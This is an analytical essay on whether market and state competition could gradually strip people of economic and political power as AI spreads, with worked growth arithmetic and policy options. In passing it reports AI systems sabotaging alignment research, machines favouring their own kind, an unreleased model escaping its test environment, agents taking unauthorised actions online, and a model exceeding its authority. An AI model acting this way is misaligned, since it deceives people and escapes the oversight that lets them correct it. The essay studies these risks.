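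Millidge pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that no organism has enough energy to be good at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a species' growth advantage depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very successful, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

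If firms got better at detecting self-favouring machines as they spread, the machines' share of the market could level off, like that of the AI-purchasing firms whose advantage disappeared once they had half of the market. But somebody would have to pay for the detection, and firms have little reason to, because a firm loses almost nothing by running a self-favouring machine as long as the machine's copies sell at the normal price.

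Millidge also argued that competition can create cooperation, because a group whose members work together can defeat individuals who fight one another. He thinks human kindness evolved this way, and that anger helps maintain cooperation by making people punish cheats. AI systems might cooperate even better than people do, because they could inspect one another's code, remember past behaviour for longer and exchange information without putting it into words.

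According to Millidge, such cooperation requires several conditions:

- The participants have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by trading with one another.
- They can communicate, and they remember who has cheated.
- They can prevent or punish cheating.
- They cannot calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they follow general rules such as "do not steal".

He doubts that AI systems will necessarily meet them all. For instance, one system might become much more powerful than any other, though it could still be weaker than all the others combined.

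Equal power may be the hardest condition for people to meet. In the discussion of the talk, one commenter said that cooperation might be a common outcome but "doesn't have to involve humans". Another noted that people's cooperation with one another has not led them to treat other species well. A third compared AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but thought a world of only corporations would be dead. Diversity among AI systems would not guarantee that people benefit either, because such an economy could still produce nothing for them.

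Millidge admitted that he had no good answer to this problem. He suggested aligning as many AI systems as possible with people, so that these systems would have a reason to band together against the others. He also hoped that brain–computer interfaces would let people take part directly in a society of AI systems.

Reputation could protect people even if they have less power than AI systems, but only indirectly. Suppose an AI-run firm can make $20 by cheating a human customer whose business is worth $1 a year. If the firm discounts future income by 10% a year, losing that customer costs it about $10, so cheating is profitable. Cheating would be unprofitable if another AI-run firm, whose business is worth $100 a year, would also leave. That firm might leave if it took the cheating as a sign that it could be next. But if the two firms' AI systems could read each other's code, the second might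 see that the first cheats only people, and keep trading with it.

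## If selection is slow, are people safe in the meantime?

If human approval costs firms about 1% of their sales, selection alone would probably take centuries to remove it from most of the economy. Some people conclude that competition is not much of a threat, or that other dangers will arrive long before it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economic incentives change what happens only by making some firms or states grow and others shrink.
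2. This selection is slow.
3. People can notice that they are losing influence, and respond, before selection has gone far.
4. Economic incentives will therefore not decide whether people keep control.

### An exchange on LessWrong

A reader raised the objection on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, under the post announcing *The Intelligence Curse*. He had skimmed the series and thought it put too much emphasis on "relatively weak/slow-acting economic effects." If people lost control for some reason other than misaligned AI, he thought the cause was much more likely to be a coup, propaganda or lobbying carried out with AI's help. The reader is very probably Chris_Leong, because the same distinctive wording about the "economics of transformative AI" appears in *All of Chris_Leong's Comments + Replies*.

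The reply is very probably by Rudolf Laine, who also discusses the future economy under the name L Rudolf L in *All of L Rudolf L's Comments + Replies*. Laine agreed that incentives ultimately take effect through selection, and that selection is often slow. But he argued against measuring its speed in years, because selection speeds up when everything else does. He added that its effects can stay hidden for decades and then appear suddenly in a crisis, an idea he took from *Anarchy as Architect* by MacInnes and colleagues. His example was the World Wars, when states quickly made changes that industrialisation had long favoured.

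Laine also pointed out that the people who run powerful organisations can plan. If they see where competition is heading, they can change course before it forces them to. AI would help them plan, so he expects rivals who do not coordinate to settle sooner on whatever is most efficient.

Laine allowed for two exceptions. A single AI system or group might become so powerful so quickly that it had no rivals, which would end selection but leave everyone at its mercy. Or rivals might coordinate well enough to escape selection pressure. Laine thought there was too little time for that, and he was not sure it would be good for most people. If the American and Chinese governments coordinated perfectly, they might become two oligarchies that ruled everyone else.

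Finally, Laine argued that coups and lobbying are not a separate problem, because both become easier once people have lost their economic role. In the Kapp Putsch of 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and the elected government fled, but millions of German workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI had run the railways, power stations and ministries, and had obeyed the new rulers, a strike would have achieved little.

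Leong answered that rapid progress, crises and better planning would help coups, propaganda and lobbying at least as much as they would help economic selection. He thought people should work either on aligning AI or on the social risks most likely to cause disaster, and that neither strategy makes the loss of economic power a priority. He may be right about what to work on first, but his answer gives no reason to think people are safe in the meantime. A slow loss of economic power could also remove what would have stopped a sudden coup.

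### Change without selection

Managers rarely wait for bankruptcy before making a change they can see would be profitable. In a hypothetical industry, a hundred equal firms all require human approval until a consultant shows them that dropping the rule would raise their profits. Seventy have managers whose bonuses depend on profit, and these managers drop the rule within a year. The other thirty keep it because their owners like having people in charge. If the rule slows those firms' growth by one percentage point a year, selection would take another 89 years to halve their share of the business from 30% to 15%.

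Slow selection protects people only where owners firmly prefer to protect them, because it gives those owners time to act on that preference. It does not restrain managers who would rather have the money.

This also limits Laine's point about planning. A good AI forecaster would advise a profit-minded manager to drop the rule now. But an owner who values human control would learn from it that keeping the rule costs her 1% of sales and that she can expect to stay in business for decades. Better planning helps people pursue their own aims, so it speeds up the change only where those aims match the incentive. In practice they may often match, because most large companies have professional managers and shareholders who mainly want returns.

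### Selection in a crisis

Crises can make selection much stronger than it looks in ordinary times. Suppose firms that require human approval usually grow as fast as firms that don't, but a crisis every twenty years closes 40% of the firms that require it and 10% of the others. If half of all firms required human approval before the crisis, 40% of the survivors would require it afterwards. Averaged over the twenty years, the firms that don't require approval have a growth advantage of about two percentage points a year, but a study of any five ordinary years would find no advantage.

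States changed through both adaptation and selection during the First World War. Britain survived and adapted, raising its standard rate of income tax from about 6% in 1914 to 30% in 1918, and the rate never returned to its pre-war level. The Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapsed, which was selection, at least if their institutions helped cause their defeat.

Crises sometimes give ordinary people more power. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30, after years of depending on them as soldiers and munitions workers. A crisis pushes a state towards whatever it needs at the time. A future government that could fight a war with automated factories and weapons would need popular support less.

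### Calendar time and growth time

The earlier example of investors who never consume shows why a slow process in years may be fast in other terms. People start with 99% of all capital and consume 30% of their return, while their rivals reinvest everything. At a 5% return, the rivals need 306 years to catch up. If the return is *r*, the growth advantage is 0.3*r*, and

years until the rivals catch up = ln(99) / (0.3*r*)

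The rivals' capital doubles every ln(2)/*r* years. Dividing one by the other gives the number of doublings:

doublings = ln(99) / (0.3 × ln 2) ≈ 22

The return has cancelled out. It changes how long a doubling takes but not how many doublings the rivals need.

| Return on capital | Rivals' capital doubles every | Rivals catch up after | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 306 years | 22 |
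| 20% | 3.5 years | 77 years | 22 |
| 100% | 8 months | 15 years | 22 |

So a forecast that selection will take centuries is partly a forecast that the economy will keep growing slowly. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, discussed much faster growth with L Rudolf L, whom he understood to expect doubling times of around a year for decades. At that rate, 22 doublings would take 22 years. Kokotajlo stressed that he was very uncertain, but guessed that a robot economy comparable to grass was only a year or two away, presumably meaning one that could reproduce about as fast as grass. If that meant doubling every month, 22 doublings would take less than two years.

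Rapid growth also makes some human habits a bigger handicap. A firm might have to wait a week for its board to approve each round of investment. If a round otherwise takes a year, the wait slows the firm by about 2%. If AI shortens the rest of the round to four weeks, the same wait slows it by 20%.

Political responses face the same difficulty. A parliament that takes five years to pass and enforce a law acts within about a third of a doubling at a 5% return, but only after seven doublings at 100%. People's share of capital would follow this path:

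| Years from the start | People's share at a 5% return | People's share at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 52% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 20% |

In the fast economy, people who waited until they had lost a sixth of their share would have about five years left before they lost half.

Slow reproduction may be why selection has seemed harmless in recent history. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor. He was wrong about the next two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. According to *Clarifying the Darwinian honeymoon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, economies could outgrow populations only because humans reproduce so slowly, and this will last only until something appears that reproduces faster. If the number of AI workers doubled every year while output doubled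 every two years, output per worker would fall by about 30% a year.

Human owners are less clearly at risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks that if AI systems did earn wages, firms could make more computers so quickly that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running an AI. AI systems would then have little left to save, and most income would still go to people who owned capital. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems that already own capital and reinvest it.

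### Losses that people cannot reverse

A slow loss is less worrying if people can stop it at any point and recover what they have lost, but a single step that is hard to reverse can make years of gradual change final. For example, a country could give AI systems permanent property rights, or put its whole army under an AI that obeys a ruler whom nobody can remove.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes a step of this kind. The chance that it happens within 50 years is about 40%, and within the 306 years of the slow example it is 95%. If people use the time to cut the yearly chance by 5% each year, the total chance never exceeds 18%.

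Other losses can be reversed, but it takes time and effort. In about 1989, the United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, few of the people who had made it were still around, and relearning the process delayed the refurbishment of some warheads by about a year. A country that had let AI run its power grid for a generation might have a similar problem, but it could need the lost skills within days.

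Irreversible steps could also protect people, for example by making the values of AI systems permanent. Discussing the longer-term future, Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued that more intelligence would tighten competition and leave less room for anything that slowed growth. But he found the arguments plausible both for an outcome where competition removes every luxury and for one where nothing can change.

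The commenter Noosphere89 replied that values could survive even fierce competition, because preserving them would take so little of an AI economy's resources. Noosphere89 argued that most changes in human values happen between generations, because people over 25 rarely change their minds about what matters. AI systems and people with very long lives could keep their values almost forever, and error correction could let an AI be copied so accurately that its values never drifted. But such permanence would be safe only for those whose interests it protected, and *The Intelligence Curse* warns that AI could make existing hierarchies permanent by ending social mobility.

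### Can people respond in time?

AI could speed up the response as well as the problem. Davidson imagines people asking millions of superintelligent AI systems, which think more than a hundred times as fast as people, to solve alignment. The systems would have years to work while disempowerment slowly unfolded. Davidson therefore doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation would help to align the next. If they were not, they would make little progress, either because they were sabotaging the work or because they had no motivation to help. Sabotage would make the danger an ordinary AI takeover, and Davidson thinks people would probably notice a lack of motivation. But he accepts that AI could stay slightly misaligned, or that people could solve the technical problem and then choose not to build AI that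 is truthful and serves human interests.

Faster research would shorten only part of a government's response. If a government needs one year to work out a policy and four years to win a vote, write the rules and enforce them, doing the research a hundred times as fast cuts the total from five years to just over four. To keep up with an economy that doubles every eight months, people would have to let AI speed up the political part too, which would mean trusting it with some of the control they were trying to protect.

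Davidson also relies on the small number of people who would need to cooperate. He expects only a few leading states and companies, whose leaders would face the same choice repeatedly. Each could gain by racing ahead once, but would then lose the others' cooperation. This can keep an agreement stable if the others discover a breach quickly. A year of undetected cheating leaves the cheat only 1% larger with a growth advantage of one percentage point, but 35% larger with the 30-point advantage in the fast economy. A lead that large might be enough to make the others' retaliation useless.

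#### Would people see it happening?

People can correct a gradual harm only if they see it, and the slower the loss, the harder it is to detect. In the 5% example, people's share of capital falls by less than 0.2 percentage points in the first decade, which is probably less than the error in any estimate of the world's wealth. In the fast example, it falls by 16 points over the same period, which would be easy to measure but would leave people much less time to act.

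Some people might also prefer not to know about the risks. In the story Davidson tells against his own view, people say they don't care what happens in twenty years. They choose AI systems that play down the risks, and ignore careful studies showing that these systems are less truthful. Sensible people see the problem, but they dislike what is happening, so they use AI less and start fewer AI companies, and their influence shrinks. Those who do join in adopt beliefs that justify it.

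This is selection among opinions, and it can work against the response that the slow-selection objection depends on. Even if the story is unlikely, it shows that a harm can grow without more influential people wanting to stop it.

#### Physical limits on growth

The most concrete reason to expect a slower process is that factories, mines and power stations take time to build. In Laine's scenario, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed from about 2028, but they still have to run expensive experiments, and extra intelligence soon stops making much difference to the rest of the economy. If such delays limited capital to doubling every three years, the rivals would need 66 years to catch up instead of 15.

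These limits can change. When a commenter said that chip factories and electricity would limit the production of computing power, L Rudolf L pointed out that chip factories and power plants are also capital. Owners who reinvest can build more of them, and a shortage gives them a strong incentive to.

Energy sets a firmer limit. By the time the rivals had caught up, total capital would have grown about 90,000-fold. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which is 8,700 times as much. If energy use grew in step with capital, the economy would need all of that sunlight while people still owned about 70% of capital. To keep growing, it would have to use much less energy for each unit of capital or find energy elsewhere. If it could do neither, returns would fall, and so would the rivals' growth advantage.

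So physical limits might leave people with most of their capital in this example. But at a 100% return, the economy would reach those limits in about 12 years. People would go through enormous change in that time and would still depend on whoever controlled the energy.

### How fast is AI spreading now?

AI use is spreading through American firms far faster than selection could spread it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If firms that used AI had a growth advantage of one percentage point a year, selection would have raised their share of business by only about 0.1 points in that time. Selection could explain the whole rise only if the advantage were about 38 points a year. Most of the change must come from firms deciding to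 adopt AI.

If the odds kept rising at this rate, half of American firms would use AI in a little over three years, and 90% in about nine. Adoption might slow well before then, because the remaining firms may have less use for AI. The survey shows that firms can adapt quickly but not that they are giving up control, because it counts a firm as using AI even if it only drafts its emails with a chatbot.

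Change inside the AI companies has been even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. No company had to close for this to happen. Anthropic says it has not yet built an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. It says such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

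In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This figure is more relevant to control than a measure of who carries out the work, because it also concerns who directs it. But people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company is also unlikely to be typical of the economy.

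Whether the pace increases depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and eight co-authors study this feedback in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They write that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to fully autonomous growth, and they prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

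A small difference in that strength can greatly change how long growth takes. Suppose a quantity takes one year to double the first time. The first 22 doublings take about five years if each takes 20% less time than the one before, but over 500 years if each takes 25% more.

Cunningham and his colleague are least certain about how much an increase in AI's capabilities speeds up progress in algorithms. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments, or AI becoming good at research without getting much better at anything else. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's parameters very loose. Even if AI's capabilities doubled ever faster, capital would not necessarily do the same, because people or machines would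 still have to build the factories.

Lawmakers have moved more slowly than any of this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI while still negotiating the rest.

### When does the objection hold?

Slow selection gives people time only in some circumstances. The most important factor is probably whether people still have the power to undo the damage. If they do, they can recover from rapid adaptation, a crisis or a late response.

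| What matters | The objection holds if | The objection fails if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Owners accept the cost of keeping people in charge | Managers give up human control to raise profits or copy rivals | Firms are adopting AI quickly, but adoption does not show who makes the decisions |
| Growth | Capital takes decades to double | Capital doubles within months | World output doubles about every 25 years, and METR cannot rule out a rapid acceleration in AI |
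| Cost of human control | It stays small, or shrinks relative to the economy | It rises as other decisions get faster | Firms today can probably bear a cost of 1% of sales for decades |
| Crises | They are rare, or hit all kinds of firm equally | They mainly remove firms that keep people in charge | In Pager's study, businesses that discriminated closed more often over a period that included a severe recession |
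| Visibility | People notice early losses and identify the cause | A boom hides the losses, or people prefer not to know | Fewer young people are getting jobs exposed to AI, but researchers disagree about the cause |
| Speed of response | AI speeds up political decisions as much as business | Laws take years while capital doubles within months | The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act |
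| Reversibility | People keep the skills and legal powers they need to change course | They lose these before they see the harm | A general strike helped to defeat the Kapp Putsch, but it worked because the country needed the strikers |

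## Can institutions change what markets select for?

Market selection favours whatever makes firms grow, and institutions can change what that is. An institution here means any rule or body that shapes competition from outside a single firm, such as property law, a regulator or a treaty. For example, a firm that skips human approval may save money, but it will grow more slowly than its rivals if a tax or fine costs it more than it saves. Institutions could therefore protect people where buyers and shareholders do not. But governments compete with one another too, which may affect which institutions last.

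### How a rule can reverse selection

Suppose human approval costs a firm 5% of its sales. By the earlier reinvestment arithmetic, 1% of sales is worth about one percentage point of growth a year, so firms without human approval have a growth advantage of five points. If a rule costs those firms an expected *e*% of their sales, then

*s* = 5 − *e*

where *s* is their remaining growth advantage in percentage points a year. Human approval loses ground while *e* is below 5 and gains ground once *e* is above 5. The table shows the effect on an industry in which firms with human approval start with half of the business.

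| Rule for firms without human approval | Expected cost (% of sales) | Their growth advantage | Share of business with human approval after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 5 points | 27% |
| A tax of 3% of sales | 3% | 2 points | 40% |
| Liability, with a 20% chance each year of damages worth 35% of sales | 7% | −2 points | 60% |
| A ban, with a 30% chance each year of a fine worth 30% of sales | 9% | −4 points | 69% |

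The table covers only selection, but firms would probably adapt faster than selection could act. A manager who dropped human approval to save 5% of sales would bring it back to avoid a cost of 7%.

Liability works less well for disasters. Suppose a firm that skips human approval has a 1% chance each year of causing harm worth seven times its annual sales. The expected harm is 7% of sales, but if the firm's assets are worth only half a year's sales, it cannot pay more than that. Its expected cost is then 0.5% of sales, and skipping human approval remains profitable. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because an insurer that had to cover the full harm would charge at least 7% of sales a year.

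A rule must also apply to everyone who sells to the same customers. If foreign firms can sell without human approval and pay no penalty, they keep their five-point advantage over domestic firms that comply.

### Taxes on capital

Taxes could also stop people's share of capital from falling to zero. Take the earlier example in which people consume 30% of a 5% return and their rivals reinvest everything. Suppose a government taxes the rivals' return at a rate *t* and gives the revenue to people, who consume 30% of that too. If *x* is the rivals' capital divided by people's capital, then

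people's growth rate = 3.5% × (1 + *tx*)

rivals' growth rate = 5% × (1 − *t*)

At first the rivals own little, so the tax raises little. As the rivals grow richer, people receive more from the tax, until both groups' wealth grows at the same rate and people's share stops falling.

| Tax on the return | People's share of capital in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 15% | 41% |
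| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | No loss |

The government would not have to identify the rival owners. It could tax everyone's return on capital, because the tax people paid on their own capital would come back to them as a group.

Davidson says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could easily tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. A commenter replied that this might be as hard as taxing companies, because AI systems could form legal organisations that blur the line between consumption, trade and investment. United States tax law already lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, so a firm that spent all its profit on new machines could owe little or no tax. The tax would then fall mainly on owners who took money out to spend, which is the opposite of what the example requires.

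A tax on wealth would avoid this problem. Taking 1.5% of capital each year raises as much as a 30% tax on a 5% return. But if returns rose to 100%, the same wealth tax would take only 1.5% of the return, so the government would have to raise the rate quickly.

Owners can also move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Countries can limit this tax competition by agreeing on a minimum rate, but a powerful country can weaken the agreement. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax. In 2025, the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of the scheme.

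### Spreading ownership

Davidson suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People's income would then depend less on yearly political decisions, because everyone would have an income from capital without the government having to redistribute money each year.

This rule would preserve the amount people own but not their share of the economy. If people spent all of a 5% return, their capital would stay the same size while the capital of rivals who reinvested everything doubled every 14 years. Rivals who started with 1% of all capital would own half of it in about 92 years. To keep pace with an economy growing 3% a year, people could spend only two fifths of their return.

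People would also depend on the state to protect what they owned. Kulveit argued in the comments that both property rights and taxes would make the state more important to people's survival. Davidson asked how this differed from today, since people already rely on the state to enforce their rights. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings can still live on their wages, but a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. Broad ownership therefore protects people from poverty only if something prevents the state, or whoever controls it, from taking their shares.

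### Audits and competition law

Audits can show buyers and regulators which AI systems serve people. In Ely and Szentes's model, a rule requiring every firm to scrap suspicious machines could prevent a disaster that no single buyer had reason to prevent. But someone must also check the auditors, because if firms choose and pay their own, lenient auditors will win more business and selection will make audits less strict.

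Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change to pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories went on to pollute less. The same rules could stop AI companies from choosing auditors who will give them favourable reports, although an AI system's loyalty is harder to measure than pollution.

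Mandatory audits also affect which firms grow. A $1 million audit takes 10% of the sales of a firm that sells $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the sales of one that sells $10 billion. Unless small firms get cheaper audits, the requirement favours large ones.

Competition law can help prevent such concentration. Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool against AI-driven inequality, along with changes to political institutions. Competition can let customers leave a firm that treats them badly, but it can also make costly protections harder to keep. A dominant firm that earns 20% of its sales as profit can easily spend 5% of sales on human approval, while a firm that earns 4% in a competitive market would lose money if it did the same.

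Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to delay or limit what they release. Suppose three AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months. A regulator might see this as a sensible precaution or as a cartel restricting supply. American law allows both the government and harmed customers to sue over illegal agreements between competitors. The companies can still lobby together for a law that requires the delay, and lawmakers could exempt some safety agreements. But if the exemption were too broad, companies could present an agreement to raise prices as a safety measure.

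### Do states serve people only because they need them?

A government would have to pass these laws and keep them in force, and Duvenaud doubts that it would. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. AI workers and soldiers would remove this advantage.

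Duvenaud thinks citizens could even become a burden. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, they would have far more time to protest, and a state that tolerated every protest might collapse. People living on government payments would also compete for the same money, so each would have less reason to defend other people's right to campaign. Any party that won an election would face the same pressures. He says the pressure might stay low for a long time while the economy grows, but he expects the frightening phase to begin when land or energy becomes scarce.

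Like firms, states can change through selection or adaptation. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. That is an average loss of about 0.75% a year, in a period of frequent wars. Since 1945, conquest has permanently ended very few states. Selection among states is therefore slow today. If citizens' rights weaken, the cause is more likely to be leaders copying a rival or fearing they will fall behind than the elimination of states that protect those rights. Leaders might also weaken rights because they no longer need popular support.

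#### The evidence from oil

Drago and Laine's comparison with resource-rich states offers a partial test of this claim, but political scientists disagree about whether oil really harms democracy.

Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This comparison may mislead, because oil-rich countries also differ from others in their history and neighbours. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not lead to dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appears only after about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry and collected the money themselves.

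If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI income depends on who receives it. A government that collected most of the profits from AI would resemble an oil state after 1980. One that collected little would be less independent of its citizens, but might depend on the AI companies instead.

Norway shows that a government can collect a lot of oil money and still serve its people. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a public fund. The fund is worth $300,000 per citizen, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it each year, or about $9,000 per citizen. This is close to Davidson's plan for broad ownership, except that the state owns the shares.

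Drago and Laine credit Norway's democratic institutions, but the country has also always depended on its people's work. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large oil income, but not that they would survive if human work were no longer needed.

Qatar is a harder case for Duvenaud's claim. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its population and do most of the work, yet citizens get far better treatment, including free health care and well-paid government jobs. The state is most generous to the people whose labour it needs least. Duvenaud could reply that Qatar's rulers need citizens' loyalty and can easily replace any one foreign worker. But the citizens have little power to remove their rulers. If AI states followed this model, people might escape absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

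### Does only wide coordination end the pressure?

Even a government that wanted to protect its people might fear that less scrupulous countries would overtake it. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. The policy would change which traits help future beings succeed, much as a tax changes which firms grow.

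In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He suggests that farming spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

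- A world government could ban practices that help competitors but harm people.
- Separate states could coordinate strongly enough to enforce a similar ban among themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. For example, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

He then gives a lower limit for the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that one is inevitable without any of these conditions:

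P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

Each probability is for the case where the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance must put the risk at 12.5% or more. To put it below 1%, they would need to think each condition about 78% likely.

This formula is useful mainly for showing how confident one must be to dismiss the risk. Its weak point is the assumption that competition always prevails unless one of the three conditions holds. In the earlier investment examples, people kept more than 98% of all capital if their consumption stopped growing, even without a world government or an agreement with their rivals. But they needed secure property rights, a kind of defensive advantage that somebody has to enforce.

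#### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Davidson writes that coordination "seems easy" to him because few states and companies are involved, governments can regulate companies, and truthful AI could help with the negotiations. At worst, he says, leaders could retreat to a bunker while their AI systems competed, and later use whatever those systems had gained.

Krueger objected that agreeing to cooperate does not settle how to divide the benefits. Suppose the United States and China would together save $100 billion by not racing. The country in the lead might demand $70 billion because it has more to give up, while the other insists on an equal share. They may then race even though either division would leave both better off. A freeze on AI development raises the same problem, because the leader would want it to start now and the follower would want to catch up first.

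Krueger also thought the AI race was already "burning the commons every day". If safe AI performs much worse than unsafe AI, as he expects, leaders would have to give up more to keep an agreement. Another commenter doubted that good advice would solve the problem, because today's leaders often choose bad advisers.

To argue against his own view, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of people who would have to agree. He still expects power to be more concentrated than that, which would make agreement easier. But a small group of leaders might agree to protect their own control and leave everyone else without any.

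Personal ties between leaders are not enough either. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that Europe's royal families were closely related just before the First World War. George V of Britain and Wilhelm II of Germany were both grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Nicholas II of Russia had married one of her granddaughters.

#### Checking that rivals keep their promises

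Agreements are easier to keep if each side can see what the other is doing. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model of two firms that develop a dangerous technology. As the technology advances, the risk grows of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop developing it, but each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

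Monitoring may be hard even when both sides agree to it. In a story Davidson tells against his own view, one country's AI has to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep its promises. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. Each AI would therefore have to be verified before it could inspect the other.

Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked people to write software for checking whether objects were real nuclear weapons, and to hide a flaw in it. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A country could have used it to claim that it had dismantled weapons it still had. Assadi therefore doubts the common claim that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by reading one another's code. If they resemble today's systems,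 their code may be nearly as hard for them to understand as our brains are for us.

Some agreements work without a world government. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves and could easily notice anyone who fished in the wrong place. Countries also cooperated to limit the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

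Several researchers want a similar agreement for AI. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. The halt is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, but it could also delay the point at which AI does nearly all work.

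### Did AI companies hold back in 2026?

AI companies faced a small test of coordination in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what one would expect if each company wants its competitors to stop first.

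Yet both leading companies paused some training that summer. OpenAI did so in August after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its AI agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests.

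In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions show that competition does not force a company to release everything it can build. But they followed visible failures that threatened the companies with lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have paused too.

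Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of restraint, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

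The real cost is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers could slow the company for longer than the delay.

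Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands for quick releases. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a company that works without it for 14 days loses seven days of progress, or about 4% of a six-month development cycle. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 45 days, or about 25%.

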